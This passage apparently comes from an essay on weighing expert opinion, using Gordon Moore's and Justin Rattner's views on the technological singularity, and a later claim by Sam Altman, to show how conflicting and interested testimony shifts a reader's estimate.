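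In the worked example, if Moore's doubt and Rattner's support each had a factor of 1.33, they would cancel out and return the reader to 50%. If Rattner's interest reduced his factor to 1.17, the reader would end up at 53%. In either case, the two statements together would change the reader's original estimate very little.

The two men largely agreed about chips. Rattner expected Moore's law to last until at least 2020, and in 2007 Moore had put its limit between 2017 and 2022. Rattner also said that faster and smaller transistors were fundamental to reaching a singularity but not enough on their own. The two experts, both from the same company, still disagreed about the singularity, so their knowledge of chips can't have settled the question for them.

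People who run AI companies have since made stronger claims than Rattner's. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity". Altman knows far more about current AI than Moore did, but his company sells it. He described the change as a continuing exponential with no single tipping point. Moore doubted a different claim, that machines would match human beings as a whole.
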